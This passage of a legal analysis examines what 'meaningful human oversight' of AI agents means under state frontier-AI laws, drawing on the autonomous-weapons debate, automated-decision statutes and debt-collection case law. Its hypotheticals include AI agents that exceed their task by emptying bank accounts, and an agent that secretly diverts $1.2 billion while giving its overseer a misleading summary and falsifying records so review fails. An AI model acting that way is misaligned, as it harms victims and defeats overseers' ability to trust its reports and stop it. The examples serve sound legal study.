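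Many delegations adopted the campaigners' phrase in their speeches, but the group's drafts moved to other words. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated December 18, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This looks like a compromise, since "control" was the campaigners' noun, while "appropriate" and "judgement" are close to US policy. The draft listed five measures for putting the phrase into practice:

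- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
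- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the new requirement as one of "control and human judgment". That wording drops "context-appropriate" and places "human" before "judgment" alone, so a lawyer could ask whether the control has to be human. The US standard raises the same kind of question about whether "meaningful" applies to all three nouns that follow it.

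Some states agreed to the wording but denied that it required anything new. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said for the record shortly before the report was adopted that "control and human judgment" set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described the report as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

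The members of the CCW met in November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but that was not enough. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that on November 21 the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and notes that it left open whether any future measures would bind states. The CCW therefore still has no rule on autonomous weapons that a court could use, only a list of elements for a possible instrument.

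### What Article 36 meant by "meaningful"

Article 36 set out its reasoning most fully in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), which begins from two premises. The first is that a machine that applies force with no human control at all is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" is needed to rule out this kind of nominal approval.

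From there, Article 36 derived four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, the weapon and the place where it will operate. A person should exercise judgment in time to affect the outcome and have a chance to intervene. There should be a framework for holding people accountable.

These elements sort the earlier examples quite well. The engineer who clicks "allow" on forty unread commands lacks information. The person whose display lags by twenty minutes gets information about the five-minute theft, but only after it is over. Article 36 would count neither as control, so it would side with the quality reading in both cases.

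### Horowitz and Scharre's three requirements

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defense analysts, offered a more permissive account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Under their account, the operator must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon and must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and the operator must be properly trained.

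Suppose a naval officer fires a missile that finds its own target in the last minute of flight. The officer has chosen to fire, has checked which ships are in the area, and knows from training and test results how the missile's seeker tells one ship from another. On Horowitz and Scharre's account, this is meaningful control, even though nobody can steer the missile or call it back after launch. If the officer fires without knowing that a ferry is crossing the area, the launch and the missile's behavior are the same, but the control is no longer meaningful because the officer lacked the information needed to judge the attack.

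Horowitz and Scharre had a practical reason for accepting control that ends at launch. Armies have used homing weapons for decades, and the states that own them would have been unlikely to agree to a standard that ruled out most of them.

A developer might use this account to argue that a well-informed instruction to an AI agent is enough. But comparing an agent to a missile is weak, because a missile flies for a few minutes and can do little except hit a target. An agent may work all weekend, find its own route to the goal and recruit other agents, so the person who starts it knows much less about what it will do. The wording of the oversight clause also weakens the developer's argument, because it describes the harmful conduct itself.

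The UN drafts support the same conclusion. The December 2025 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator's intervention in those tasks, and added that a weapon still fits the definition if a human has set the parameters of the target. Before the September adoption, the chair distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation, and a category from which the weapon selects targets. He explained that only the second plainly leaves the weapon within the definition. For an AI agent, the difference would be between "break into this server" and "find a hospital with weak security and break in". Neither instruction has anyone watching how the agent carries it out, but the second also leaves the choice of victim to the agent.

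### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, draws on theories of moral responsibility. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea that people control their actions when whatever produces those actions responds to reasons, and it proposes two conditions for human control of machines.

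The first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander who wants to spare civilians sends a drone to destroy enemy air-defense radars. The drone attacks any source of a certain kind of radio signal, and it attacks a civilian airport that gives off a similar one. The drone responded to the signal, which the commander cared about only as a clue to where the radars were. It did not respond to the fact that the airport was civilian, which the commander cared about most. It fails the tracking condition even if the commander was watching it on video.

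The second condition, tracing, is that it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the drone's engineers knew that it confused the two signals but did not know where the army would use it, while the commander knew about the airport but not about the confusion. Nobody was then in a position to answer for the result. The army could satisfy the condition by putting an officer in charge who had been told both facts.

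Tracing helps in interpreting the oversight clause, up to a point. If a company runs an agent and each employee assumes that another is watching it, a court can reasonably ask whether anyone understood what the agent was doing and knew they were responsible for watching it. If no one did, there was probably no meaningful supervision. But tracing can also lead back to a designer who finished work a year before the agent carried out an attack. That may be a good reason to hold the designer responsible, but it doesn't show that the designer oversaw the attack.

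Tracking fits the legal standard much less well, because in ordinary English people can oversee a process that goes wrong. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect overdue debts, and the agent empties strangers' bank accounts because it has found working passwords. The agent has failed to track anyone's good reasons. If meaningful oversight required tracking, every malfunction of this sort would count as unsupervised, even with ten alert people watching.

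The moral part of the tracking condition creates a second difficulty. If a thief checks each of an agent's commands and the agent obeys him, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account might still imply that the theft lacks meaningful human control, because greed is unlikely to be what they meant by a relevant moral reason. The oversight clause does not test the overseer's motives, so a court that adopted the tracking condition would be adding such a test.

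### The American alternative: appropriate human judgment

The US Department of Defense had its own formula before Article 36 proposed one. It issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US delegation told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation.

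The directive also requires "judgment" rather than "control", so a commander can decide where and when to use a weapon and then leave it to operate. To support that judgment, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate it. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must also approve the development, and then the fielding, of most new autonomous weapons.

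"Appropriate" would be a bad substitute for "meaningful" in the state laws, because the appropriate level of supervision depends on the task, and for some tasks it may be none. If an agent doing a dull job were left alone for a week and then stole a billion dollars, the developer could argue that its supervision had been appropriate until the theft. The oversight clause concerns whether meaningful oversight existed, not whether it was reasonable to do without it.

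The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. An agent under standby control could therefore be "autonomous" in the Pentagon's sense and still be meaningfully supervised under SB 53. Expert witnesses from defense work may need to be reminded of this difference.

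### Whether the vagueness matters

Critics have long suspected that so many governments liked "meaningful human control" because each could read its own policy into it. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof made this point with some sympathy, observing that the phrase had gained broad support without any consensus on what it required. Turkey's statement in September 2026 illustrates the same problem in different words, because Turkey accepted a requirement on the understanding that it added nothing.

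Article 36 used "meaningful" as an openly imprecise term, partly to signal that states still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. It preferred the word to "appropriate" or "effective" because "meaningful" was general and suggested human understanding instead of paperwork. The defense of this approach is that open standards acquire content through use, as "reasonable care" in negligence law has through generations of decisions by judges and juries. Crootof also thought that existing humanitarian law could supply a minimum, so that no reading of "meaningful human control" would permit what that law already forbids.

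The record in Geneva only partly supports the reply. By December 2025 the delegates had developed a slogan into a draft with time limits, area limits and a means of deactivation. That was real progress, but a year later they had not agreed to turn the draft into binding rules. An open standard becomes more specific when somebody has the power to decide cases under it, and the CCW has no such body.

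Courts can interpret the state laws, so the reply should be stronger there. But judges can develop a standard only through the cases that reach them, and few may, because incident reports are confidential, only the state can seek penalties, and the harm threshold is very high. If courts had applied "reasonable care" only in cases where more than fifty people were hurt, its meaning would have stayed vague for a long time.

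### Whether the state legislatures borrowed the phrase

The legislatures could plausibly have taken the oversight clause from the weapons literature, given the shared word "meaningful" and the shared concern about humans who are present in name only, but these similarities don't establish that they did. The drafters could have combined SB 1047's three nouns with New York's "no meaningful" without reading anything about weapons. They also had civilian models for "meaningful" in rules on human review of automated decisions.

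The choice of noun is further evidence against direct borrowing. The campaigners' phrase is about "control", and the drafters of SB 53 used that word in the loss-of-control branch but not in the oversight clause. If anything, New York's 2025 wording is closer to the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's 2012 definition includes the phrase "without further intervention by a human operator". The latest UN version uses "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The similarity may be coincidence, since "intervention" is the ordinary word for stepping in.

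Unless a statement by a sponsor or drafter connects the state laws to the weapons debate, the safest description is that the two share some vocabulary and a problem.

Even a clear statement might carry little weight in court. The California Supreme Court explained in *Quintano v. Mercury Casualty* (1995) that courts generally do not consider the views of an individual legislator, including a bill's author, because they look for the intent of the legislature as a whole. A stronger doctrine applies to terms of art. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court presumed that when a legislature borrows words with a long legal tradition, it adopts the ideas attached to them. The oversight clause would not qualify, because it does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control" and the phrase has no settled legal meaning.

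### What a court could still use

A court can learn from the debate over autonomous weapons without finding that the oversight clause borrowed from that debate, just as it might learn from a good treatise. Four considerations recur in the debate, and the clause's text supports some of them better than others.

| Consideration | In the weapons debate | For an engineer supervising an agent | Support in the oversight clause |
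|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The user knows the aim, the weapon and the surroundings | The engineer knows which systems the agent is acting on and what it is doing there | Strong, since nobody can oversee conduct they know nothing about |
| Time | Judgment and intervention can come before the harm | A stop command takes effect before the money leaves | Strong for "intervention", and implied for the other nouns on the quality reading |
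| Authority | The operator can refuse or end the attack | The engineer has the permissions, and the employer's backing, to halt the work | Fairly strong, since "supervision" usually includes a power to direct |
| Responsibility | Somebody understands the system and answers for it | A particular person knows that watching the agent is their job | Weak, since the clause concerns the oversight that took place and not who is to blame |

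Information is the most useful of the four, and also the most disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commented on the 2026 draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It described testing, predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly treats users' "functional understanding" of a weapon as a key part of such control. On this view, an engineer who reads every command but doesn't know how the agent tends to behave may be overseeing less than it appears.

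In September, the delegates in Geneva faced the question of whether the person must actually understand the system or only be able to. The December draft had required states to ensure that the people involved understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on the day before the adoption, the chair changed this because understanding is "difficult to ensure". The revised paragraph required only that the system "can be understood".

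That change concerned a weapon's general characteristics and not a single decision to fire, so it is only an analogy. Still, it shows why the weapons debate cannot settle the case of the forty clicks. A developer would say that the chance to read the commands was enough, and Article 36 would disagree. Article 36 has the stronger argument under the oversight clause, because the clause describes what accompanied the conduct, and a chance that nobody took is at most available oversight.

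The UN measures that limit a weapon in advance are harder to classify. A company can restrict an agent to certain servers, cap its spending and switch it off after an hour, much as the December draft would have states restrict a weapon's area, targets and duration. These limits may prevent the harm, and safety staff should give them credit in a forecast. When harm happens anyway, a spending cap doesn't show that a person was watching, so limits help to show meaningful oversight mainly if they bring a human back in, for instance by making the agent stop and ask a person when it reaches a limit.

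### Where the comparison fails

The weapons standard would require states and commanders to keep meaningful control, and someone would be at fault for an attack carried out without it. The oversight clause imposes no such duty, and the person who failed to supervise may be a customer the developer has never met. Arguments about whether it is fair to blame a commander for a weapon's mistake therefore have little bearing on the clause.

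The difference also affects how strict the standard should be. Horowitz and Scharre kept their requirements modest to avoid condemning weapons that armies already used. A demanding reading of the oversight clause gives developers more to assess and disclose, but it doesn't outlaw anything. Developers can still complain about uncertainty, but they can't use the objection from the weapons debate that a strict standard would ban useful systems.

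Humanitarian law also gives the weapons debate a way to judge how much control is enough, which the state laws lack. A commander needs enough control to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and one can infer from those rules how much information and time the commander needs. No similar rules govern a theft by an AI agent, because there is no lawful way to carry out the theft. The nearest equivalent is to ask what a person would have needed to notice the crime and stop it.

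Finally, the state definitions exclude lawful activity of the federal government, so the clause largely does not cover US military weapons, even though autonomous weapons did most to make "meaningful" a contested word. If the US military lawfully uses a frontier model in a weapon, the resulting risk is outside all three laws, regardless of what Directive 3000.09 requires or how little human supervision there was. The exclusion does not mention foreign armed forces, so a developer whose model ended up in another country's weapons could not rely on it.

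## Tests of human involvement in other statutes and regulations

Countries have never agreed on what meaningful human control of a weapon requires, but legislatures and regulators have written tests of human involvement for employers, lenders and public agencies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. These tests distinguish decisions in which a person really took part from those the software in effect made alone. A court could borrow from them when it interprets the oversight clause. Most of them favor the quality reading, under which human involvement counts only if it could have changed the outcome.

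### New York's twice-repealed definition

New York has come closest to defining "meaningful", the clause's most disputed word. Its legislature passed the LOADinG Act ("legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government") in June 2024, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 21, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543* (2024). The act barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in other ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review".

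The New York State Assembly's *LOADinG Act* (2024) defined this as "review, oversight and control" of the process by people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functionality, were trained to use it, and had "the authority to intervene or alter the decision". The definition mostly covers the reviewer's qualifications and powers, and does not specify what the reviewer must read. A trained official who approved every case without reading it could claim to satisfy most of the definition, although the word "review" would weaken that claim.

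The duty was due to begin a year after the signing but never took effect. Byte Back, a newsletter on technology law, reported that Hochul signed an amendment removing it on February 14, 2025. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 822*, also removed the definition, and instead required agencies to publish lists of the software they use for employment decisions.

The definition then returned in a new bill on automated decisions. According to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025), the bill became law on December 19, 2025, the same month Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The Assembly's version, the New York State Assembly's *A. 8295-D* (2025), repeated the definition almost word for word and extended the rules to local governments, school districts and public universities. But it did not clearly restore the duty, because it mentioned human review only in its provisions on impact assessments,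 and those referred back to a section that only required agencies to disclose their tools.

This second version was also due to take effect after a year, and the legislature again acted before it did. The New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026) repealed the whole article and was signed on February 13, 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Six weeks later, Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, which does not define "meaningful".

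A developer would argue that New York's legislature dropped a definition twice and then chose to leave "meaningful" undefined, so a court should not restore the definition. The state has a good answer, because the legislature was rejecting a burden on public agencies, and once that burden was gone, the law no longer used the term and did not need to define it. The repeals therefore reveal little about what New York legislators think "meaningful" means. The definition is still some evidence of how they have used the word, but it has never been in force and would not bind a court.

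### California's privacy rules

California's best test of human involvement is in its rules on technology that makes significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which administers the state's consumer privacy law, adopted the rules in July 2025. The state office that reviews regulations approved them on September 22, 2025 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), the month SB 53 became law. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

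That part applies when a business uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, under which the human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- "review and analyze" the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

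The second requirement goes further than New York's definition because it concerns what the reviewer did, so a qualified person who did not look at the material would not meet it.

Under these rules, a business may let software decide alone, but it then takes on duties to consumers, such as giving notice and, in many cases, letting them opt out. Much as under the oversight clause in SB 53, the absence of a human brings the activity within the law but is not itself a violation.

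The drafting history of this definition helps the state. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human's decision. The agency explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) that it had narrowed the rules, partly in response to public comments, to "a use without any human involvement", but it still defined human involvement by the reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority. A lawmaker can therefore restrict a rule to cases with no human involvement and still not count a person who reviewed nothing, which weakens the argument developers can draw from SB 53's change from "limited" to "no meaningful".

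This comparison has limits because the agency is not the legislature, and no known record shows that SB 53's drafters consulted its rules. A regulation can also give a phrase a meaning that ordinary readers would not expect. The agency had to define "human involvement" to make the phrase so demanding, while in SB 53 only the adjective "meaningful" could make the standard that strict.

### SB 833 and a bill on workplace decisions

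California's legislature considered a more direct rule in SB 833, a bill about state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure such as power, water and transport. The bill's first version, as reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), declared an intent to forbid AI from making or carrying out plans for such infrastructure. By July 2025 the bill instead required a "human oversight mechanism". A person had to monitor the system's operations in real time, and a person had to review and approve each proposed plan or action before the system carried it out.

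The second part had an exception for cases where the responsible staff found that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive". The agency then had to review the system's actions periodically instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis from the committee that also examined SB 53 that month, described this as flexibility to suit each agency's circumstances. The exception replaced only the approval step, so somebody still had to watch the system in real time. A developer might cite the exception to show that Californian lawmakers regarded after-the-fact review as a form of human oversight, but such review was never sufficient by itself.

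SB 833 passed the Senate 37 to 0 but stalled in committee on August 13, 2026, and did not become law. Like SB 1047, it is therefore weak evidence of legislative intent. Its operative text also did not use the word "meaningful". It is more useful as an example of what oversight of a working system, rather than a single decision, might involve.

A workplace bill that California lawmakers passed in August 2026 contains another possible test. It would require a human to "review and corroborate" a decision to fire or discipline an employee if an automated system was the primary evaluator, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article reproduced by the California State Senate. Corroborating a decision means finding support for it outside the system's own output, so rereading the software's reasons would not be enough. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier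 version in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Anyone relying on the new wording should first check whether he signed the 2026 bill.

### Colorado's ban on defaulting to the machine

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has the most detailed definition of human review among the American texts. People who lose a job opportunity, a loan or another listed benefit can ask for "meaningful human review" if an automated system materially influenced the decision. The business must provide the review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant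 primary evidence and be someone who "does not default to the system output".

That last requirement directly addresses nominal approval, but it is hard to apply to a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the machine may have weighed the evidence and found that the machine was right. A record of many decisions would be better evidence, particularly if it showed how long each one took and which files the reviewer opened. A high approval rate proves little without those details, because even careful reviewers would approve most of a reliable system's outputs.

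Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it. Colorado's Attorney General must adopt rules on human review by the same date, and those rules may give more detail on what a reviewer must do. Colorado enacted its definition after California and New York had adopted the oversight clause, so neither the definition nor the rules can show what legislators in those two states meant.

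### British and European tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses almost the same wording as the oversight clause. Under it, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act became law in June 2025, the same month New York's legislature passed a bill containing the phrase "no meaningful human intervention", but there is no sign that either text influenced the other.

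The British Parliament did not define "meaningful" either. It named one factor to consider: how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. It also let a government minister specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The British act is the closest to the US laws in wording, but it offers little guidance to a court interpreting them.

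The European Union's main rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". The article does not describe the human involvement that would take a decision outside the rule, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 do. Under the guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. A company cannot avoid the rule by inventing a human role. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

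Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

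The AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the type of system. The date makes little difference to a US court, because the court would borrow the Act's wording without applying the Act itself.

### The criteria side by side

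The table lists what each text expressly requires of the human, or of the system's design in the case of Article 14.

| Text | Understanding of the system | Access to relevant information | Time | Authority to change the result | Actual use of that authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's LOADinG Act (definition repealed) | Risks, limitations and functionality, with training | Not stated | Review must be "continued and operational" | Required | Only what "review" implies |
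| California's privacy rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not stated | Required | The reviewer must analyze the information |
| California's SB 833 (not enacted) | Annual safety training for responsible staff | Not stated | Live monitoring, and approval before action with an exception | Implied by the approval step | A person must review and approve, with the same exception |
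| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Training, and the output's uses, limitations and main factors | Relevant, available primary evidence | Not stated | Required | The reviewer must not default to the output |
| UK act of 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Involvement "in the taking of the decision" |
| EU data protection guidelines | Competence | All relevant data | Not stated | Required | Actual influence on the result |
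| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Capacities and limitations | Enough to interpret the output | Oversight during use | Ability to override and stop | Not required by this article |

The most common requirement is that the reviewer have authority to change the decision. The drafters evidently thought that a person without that authority has no meaningful part in the decision, however knowledgeable they are. Time gets the least attention, and none of the texts specifies how long a reviewer must have. That omission is understandable in rules about loans and benefits, where an application can usually wait a day, but it is a serious weakness for overseeing an agent that can send hundreds of commands in a minute.

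### One approval under every test

Suppose a multinational company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent prepares a batch of 900 payments worth $1.2 billion and secretly replaces the suppliers' bank details with details of accounts it has opened. It shows an employee a one-line summary, "900 invoices checked and ready to pay". The employee has training in the payment system, can open every invoice and bank record, and can reject any payment. The employee reads the summary and approves the batch, and the company loses the money within minutes.

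These laws were written for decisions about a person's job, loan or benefits, not for paying a supplier. The LOADinG Act exempted internal tools for "processing payments" if they did not materially affect people's rights or welfare. A court that used these laws' criteria here would have to do so by analogy.

Under **California's privacy rules**, the approval would not count as human involvement because the employee did not analyze the bank details, which were plainly relevant. The company might argue that the summary was the agent's output and that the employee reviewed it, but the rules also require analysis of other relevant information.

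The employee's involvement fails even more clearly under Colorado's act, because the employee looked at none of the available primary evidence (the invoices and bank records) and defaulted to the system's output.

Under the EU guidelines, the approval looks like a token gesture. The employee had the authority, and probably the competence, to change the result, but did not consider all the relevant data.

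The company's argument is strongest under New York's definition. The employee had the training and the power to intervene, and would satisfy the definition if reading one line counts as a "review". But calling that a review of 900 payments stretches the word, so the approval probably fails here too.

**SB 833.** The employee approved the action before the agent carried it out, but nobody monitored the agent in real time while it changed the bank details. The arrangement would therefore fail the bill's first requirement, regardless of what "review" means in the second.

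Under the UK act, the answer depends almost entirely on how a court understands "meaningful". Parliament named only one factor, profiling, which is irrelevant to supplier payments.

Under Article 14, the result depends on the product's design. If the employee could easily open the records, understand them and stop the batch, the design might comply even though the employee did none of those things. Proof that a system complies with Article 14 is therefore poor evidence that anyone oversaw what it did on a given day.

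Suppose instead that the employee is diligent, opens the fifty largest payments and compares the bank details with the company's supplier file, but the agent has altered that file too, so the theft still succeeds. The employee now has a strong case under Colorado's test, having examined the available evidence and trusted the summary only after checking it. A strict version of the quality reading might still treat the payments as unsupervised, because nothing the employee saw could have revealed the problem. The borrowed tests support a more moderate version, which would accept an honest and competent review of the evidence even if the agent had falsified it. The loss-of-control branch might still cover such an agent.

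### Whether a court should borrow

Several groups of drafters, working on similar problems, reached similar answers, repeatedly combining authority with some real engagement with the decision. This is the best reason to borrow from their texts. When a statute leaves an ordinary word undefined, a court can look at how careful people use it, and these texts are good evidence of how lawmakers use "meaningful" to describe human involvement. New York's definition also uses the words "oversight" and "intervene", which closely match two of the three nouns in the oversight clause.

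A developer would first reply that these laws protect individuals from unfair decisions, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about disasters. California case law partly supports this reply. In *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), a mother faced prosecution after treating her dying child with prayer instead of medicine. She relied on a religious exemption in a law on child support, but the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to the laws on manslaughter and child endangerment because those laws had a different purpose. A court could likewise refuse to apply a definition from privacy law to SB 53. The reply is weaker if the court uses the privacy rules only as evidence of ordinary usage, as it would use a dictionary.

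The second reply is that other laws impose a duty to supervise, so their drafters had reason to describe good supervision in detail, while the oversight clause only describes a kind of harm. This is a fair objection to using New York's definition, Colorado's act, SB 833 or Article 14 as models. It does not hold for California's privacy rules or the British and European data protection laws, which are better models because the absence of human involvement helps determine whether their rules apply at all.

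Developers can also point out that the legislatures did not define "meaningful", and that New York's legislators knew how to define meaningful human review but did not do so in the RAISE Act. Leaving out a particular definition does not show that they meant the word to have no content, so a court still has to decide what it means.

New York required "review, oversight **and** control", so an agency needed all three. The oversight clause uses "or", so any one of oversight, intervention or supervision is enough. A court that adopted New York's full definition would turn these alternatives into requirements that must all be met, making the autonomous-conduct branch much wider than its text allows.

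It would be sensible for courts to borrow only some parts of these tests. A court can reasonably require that the person considered relevant information about what the agent was doing and had the power to change it, because both are part of overseeing something. Requirements for formal training or official designation belong in laws that tell organizations how to arrange their reviews, which is not the aim of the oversight clause. Suppose an untrained night guard sees money leaving the company's accounts, understands that something is wrong and unplugs the server halfway through the theft. The guard would fail the New York and Colorado definitions, but it would be very odd to say that no human had meaningfully intervened.

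## When an approval counts: court decisions on nominal review

The statutory tests describe a reviewer in the abstract, but courts have had to decide whether particular people's sign-offs meant anything, sometimes when the person had hundreds of items to approve in a day. The fullest set of decisions concerns American lawyers who collect debts. Judges expect "meaningful" involvement from those lawyers and have rejected approvals that took a few seconds. In separate cases about telephone marketing, a single click was enough. None of these decisions binds a state court interpreting SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but they come closer than the statutes to the problem of the engineer who clicks "allow" forty times.

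### What a lawyer's signature implies

The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids debt collectors to imply falsely that a message comes from an attorney. Judges added the word "meaningful", which does not appear in that rule, when they had to decide whether a letter with a lawyer's name on it was really "from" the lawyer.

The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), from the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. Jackson was general counsel to a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year on behalf of a magazine publisher. Clomon received one about a debt of $9.42. According to *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), Jackson had approved the form letter and the computer procedure that produced it, but he never looked at debtors' files or saw individual letters before they went out. The court held that the letters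 were misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case.

Ten years later, in *Miller v. Wolpoff & Abramson* (2003), the same court considered a lawyer who had done a little more. A customer of the department store Lord & Taylor had refused to pay a $1,618.14 charge. According to New York Legal Ethics' *Second Circuit Orders Discovery on Debt Collection Practices*, a partner at the store's law firm reviewed the file and then "activated a print command", which produced the first collection letter. The court set no minimum standard of review, but a client's word that a debt is overdue is not enough. It told judges to consider what information the lawyer reviewed, how long the review took, and whether any legal judgment went into the decision to send the letter.

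The Second Circuit sent the case back for more evidence about the review. After a trial, Judge Roslynn Mauskopf ruled for Miller in 2009. Two lawyers at the New York firm that had taken over the claim signed 211 letters on the day they signed Miller's. She compared the basic data about a debtor to "name, rank, and serial number", and held that a lawyer could not form a professional judgment from it. She said the lawyers should at least have read the credit card agreement and the store's own records of its attempts to collect.

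The Seventh Circuit took a similar view, in words closer to those of the oversight clause. In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), it said that a lawyer's letter implies that a lawyer "directly controlled or supervised the process" behind it. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer had looked at nearly every account, but only for a few seconds and only to check the data for errors. The court did not regard this quick check as supervision. It called the work "ministerial" and found the letters misleading.

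### Four seconds, and less than a minute

The *Bock* case raised the same issue about a lawsuit instead of a letter. Midland Funding bought Daniel Bock's credit card debt of about $8,000 and hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect it. The firm's software and non-lawyer staff checked the file for signs of death, bankruptcy or a bad address, and filled in a standard complaint. The only lawyer in the process, Ralph Gulko, saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If nothing looked wrong, he typed "GD", for "good", and the firm filed the suit.

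Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. At four seconds each, the reviews would have taken about 45 minutes in total.

McNulty, a federal trial judge, did not object to automation itself, but he held that a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted or carefully reviewed it, and must have made a reasonable inquiry, enough to believe in good faith that the claim has support in fact and law. Gulko had done neither. Nobody at the firm had read the card agreement or the document that supposedly transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by alleging that Midland owned the account. McNulty wrote that the four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had already learned the relevant facts another way.

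The ten rejections show that Gulko had the power to refuse and used it. An engineer may likewise stop every command that a program has marked in red and approve all the others. Stopping the marked commands proves some involvement, but it doesn't show that the engineer understood the unmarked ones.

The firm also argued that the allegations against Bock were true. McNulty called this a red herring, since the case was about whether a lawyer had been involved, not whether Bock owed the money. By the same reasoning, the result of an AI agent's actions, whether harmless or disastrous, doesn't prove whether anyone was supervising it.

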